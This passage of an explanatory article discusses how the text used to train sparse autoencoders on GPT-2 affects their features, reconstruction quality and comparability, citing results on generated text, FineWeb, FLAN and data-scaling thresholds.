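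| Accuracy on Yelp reviews | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% |

The accuracies are for simple classifiers that take the SAE's reconstruction as input. Generated text gives the highest accuracy in all three tasks, but it leads FineWeb by less than one percentage point, and two seeds are too few to show that such a small difference is reliable. The paper calls a feature fake if it fires on more than 10% of random token sequences. Generated text produces fewer fake features than the Pile, but the difference is only half a feature out of 12,288.

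The idea has more support in extreme cases, which the researchers tested only on Pythia. For Pythia 2.8B, autoencoders trained with different seeds shared 29.1% of their features when trained on generated text, but only 12.8% when trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B, the figures were 71.5% and 61.1%, and two other instruction collections did about as well as generated text. It seems worth avoiding text that is very unlike a model's training data, but for GPT-2, ordinary web text appears to work about as well as text the model generated.

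These results are compatible with the low matching rates in Cho's earlier post, where Cho compared SAEs trained on different texts. The later paper compares SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds, so two texts can have equal scores even if they lead to quite different features.

### More text of the same kind

The amount of text seems to be less of a problem than its variety. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) measured how many different activations an SAE needs if training can reuse them, using Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen models but not GPT-2. With about 32,000 features and 640 million training tokens in total, using more than 40 million different activations from web text did not noticeably improve reconstruction on Llama. The threshold was also 40 million for Python code, but 80 million for mathematical text.

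Bloom trained a somewhat smaller dictionary on 300 million tokens, using each token once. If the finding carries over to GPT-2, more OpenWebText would hardly have improved his average reconstruction. But an SAE can reconstruct activations well on average and still lack rare features. Koriagin and colleagues point out that an SAE trained on reused activations cannot learn a feature that never occurs in them. By the same calculation as for empty dashboards, a feature that fires once per 100 million tokens has a 67% chance of being absent from 40 million samples, but only a 5% chance of being absent from 300 million. More text of the same kind cannot help if that kind of text never covers the feature's subject. The researchers trained and tested each SAE on the same kind of text, so they did not measure how well an SAE trained on web pages would work on code.

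### Is a common text an advantage?

Using OpenWebText every time is reasonable because it makes GPT-2 dictionaries easier to compare. If two dictionaries share a training text, differences between them must come from something else, such as their design, width or seed. If every maker had chosen a different text, nobody could tell how much of the difference was due to the text, and Cho's results suggest that it would have been a lot. OpenWebText is also a sensible choice for GPT-2 because it resembles the text the model learned from.

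Comparing dictionaries trained on the same text cannot show how that text affected their features. If a feature appears in two dictionaries of different designs, both trained on OpenWebText, it probably does not depend on the design, but it may still depend on the text. A fair comparison of reconstruction quality requires testing the dictionaries on the same text, which is possible even if their training texts differ.

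Ideally, most dictionaries would be trained on the same text, with a few controls that differ only in their training text. Some of these controls now exist for GPT-2. Cho and colleagues have published their SAEs, and their settings list ten for layer 8 of GPT-2 small: two seeds each for OpenWebText, the Pile, FineWeb, TinyStories and generated text. Delisle and Tan have also released SAEs trained on WikiText, but those differ from Bloom's in many other ways.

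A user who finds an interesting feature in Bloom's layer 8 dictionary can look for it in all ten SAEs, after checking that they read the same hook point. If it appears in both OpenWebText SAEs and none of the others, it probably depends on that text. If it appears in neither, the cause could be their TopK design or smaller width, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the text.
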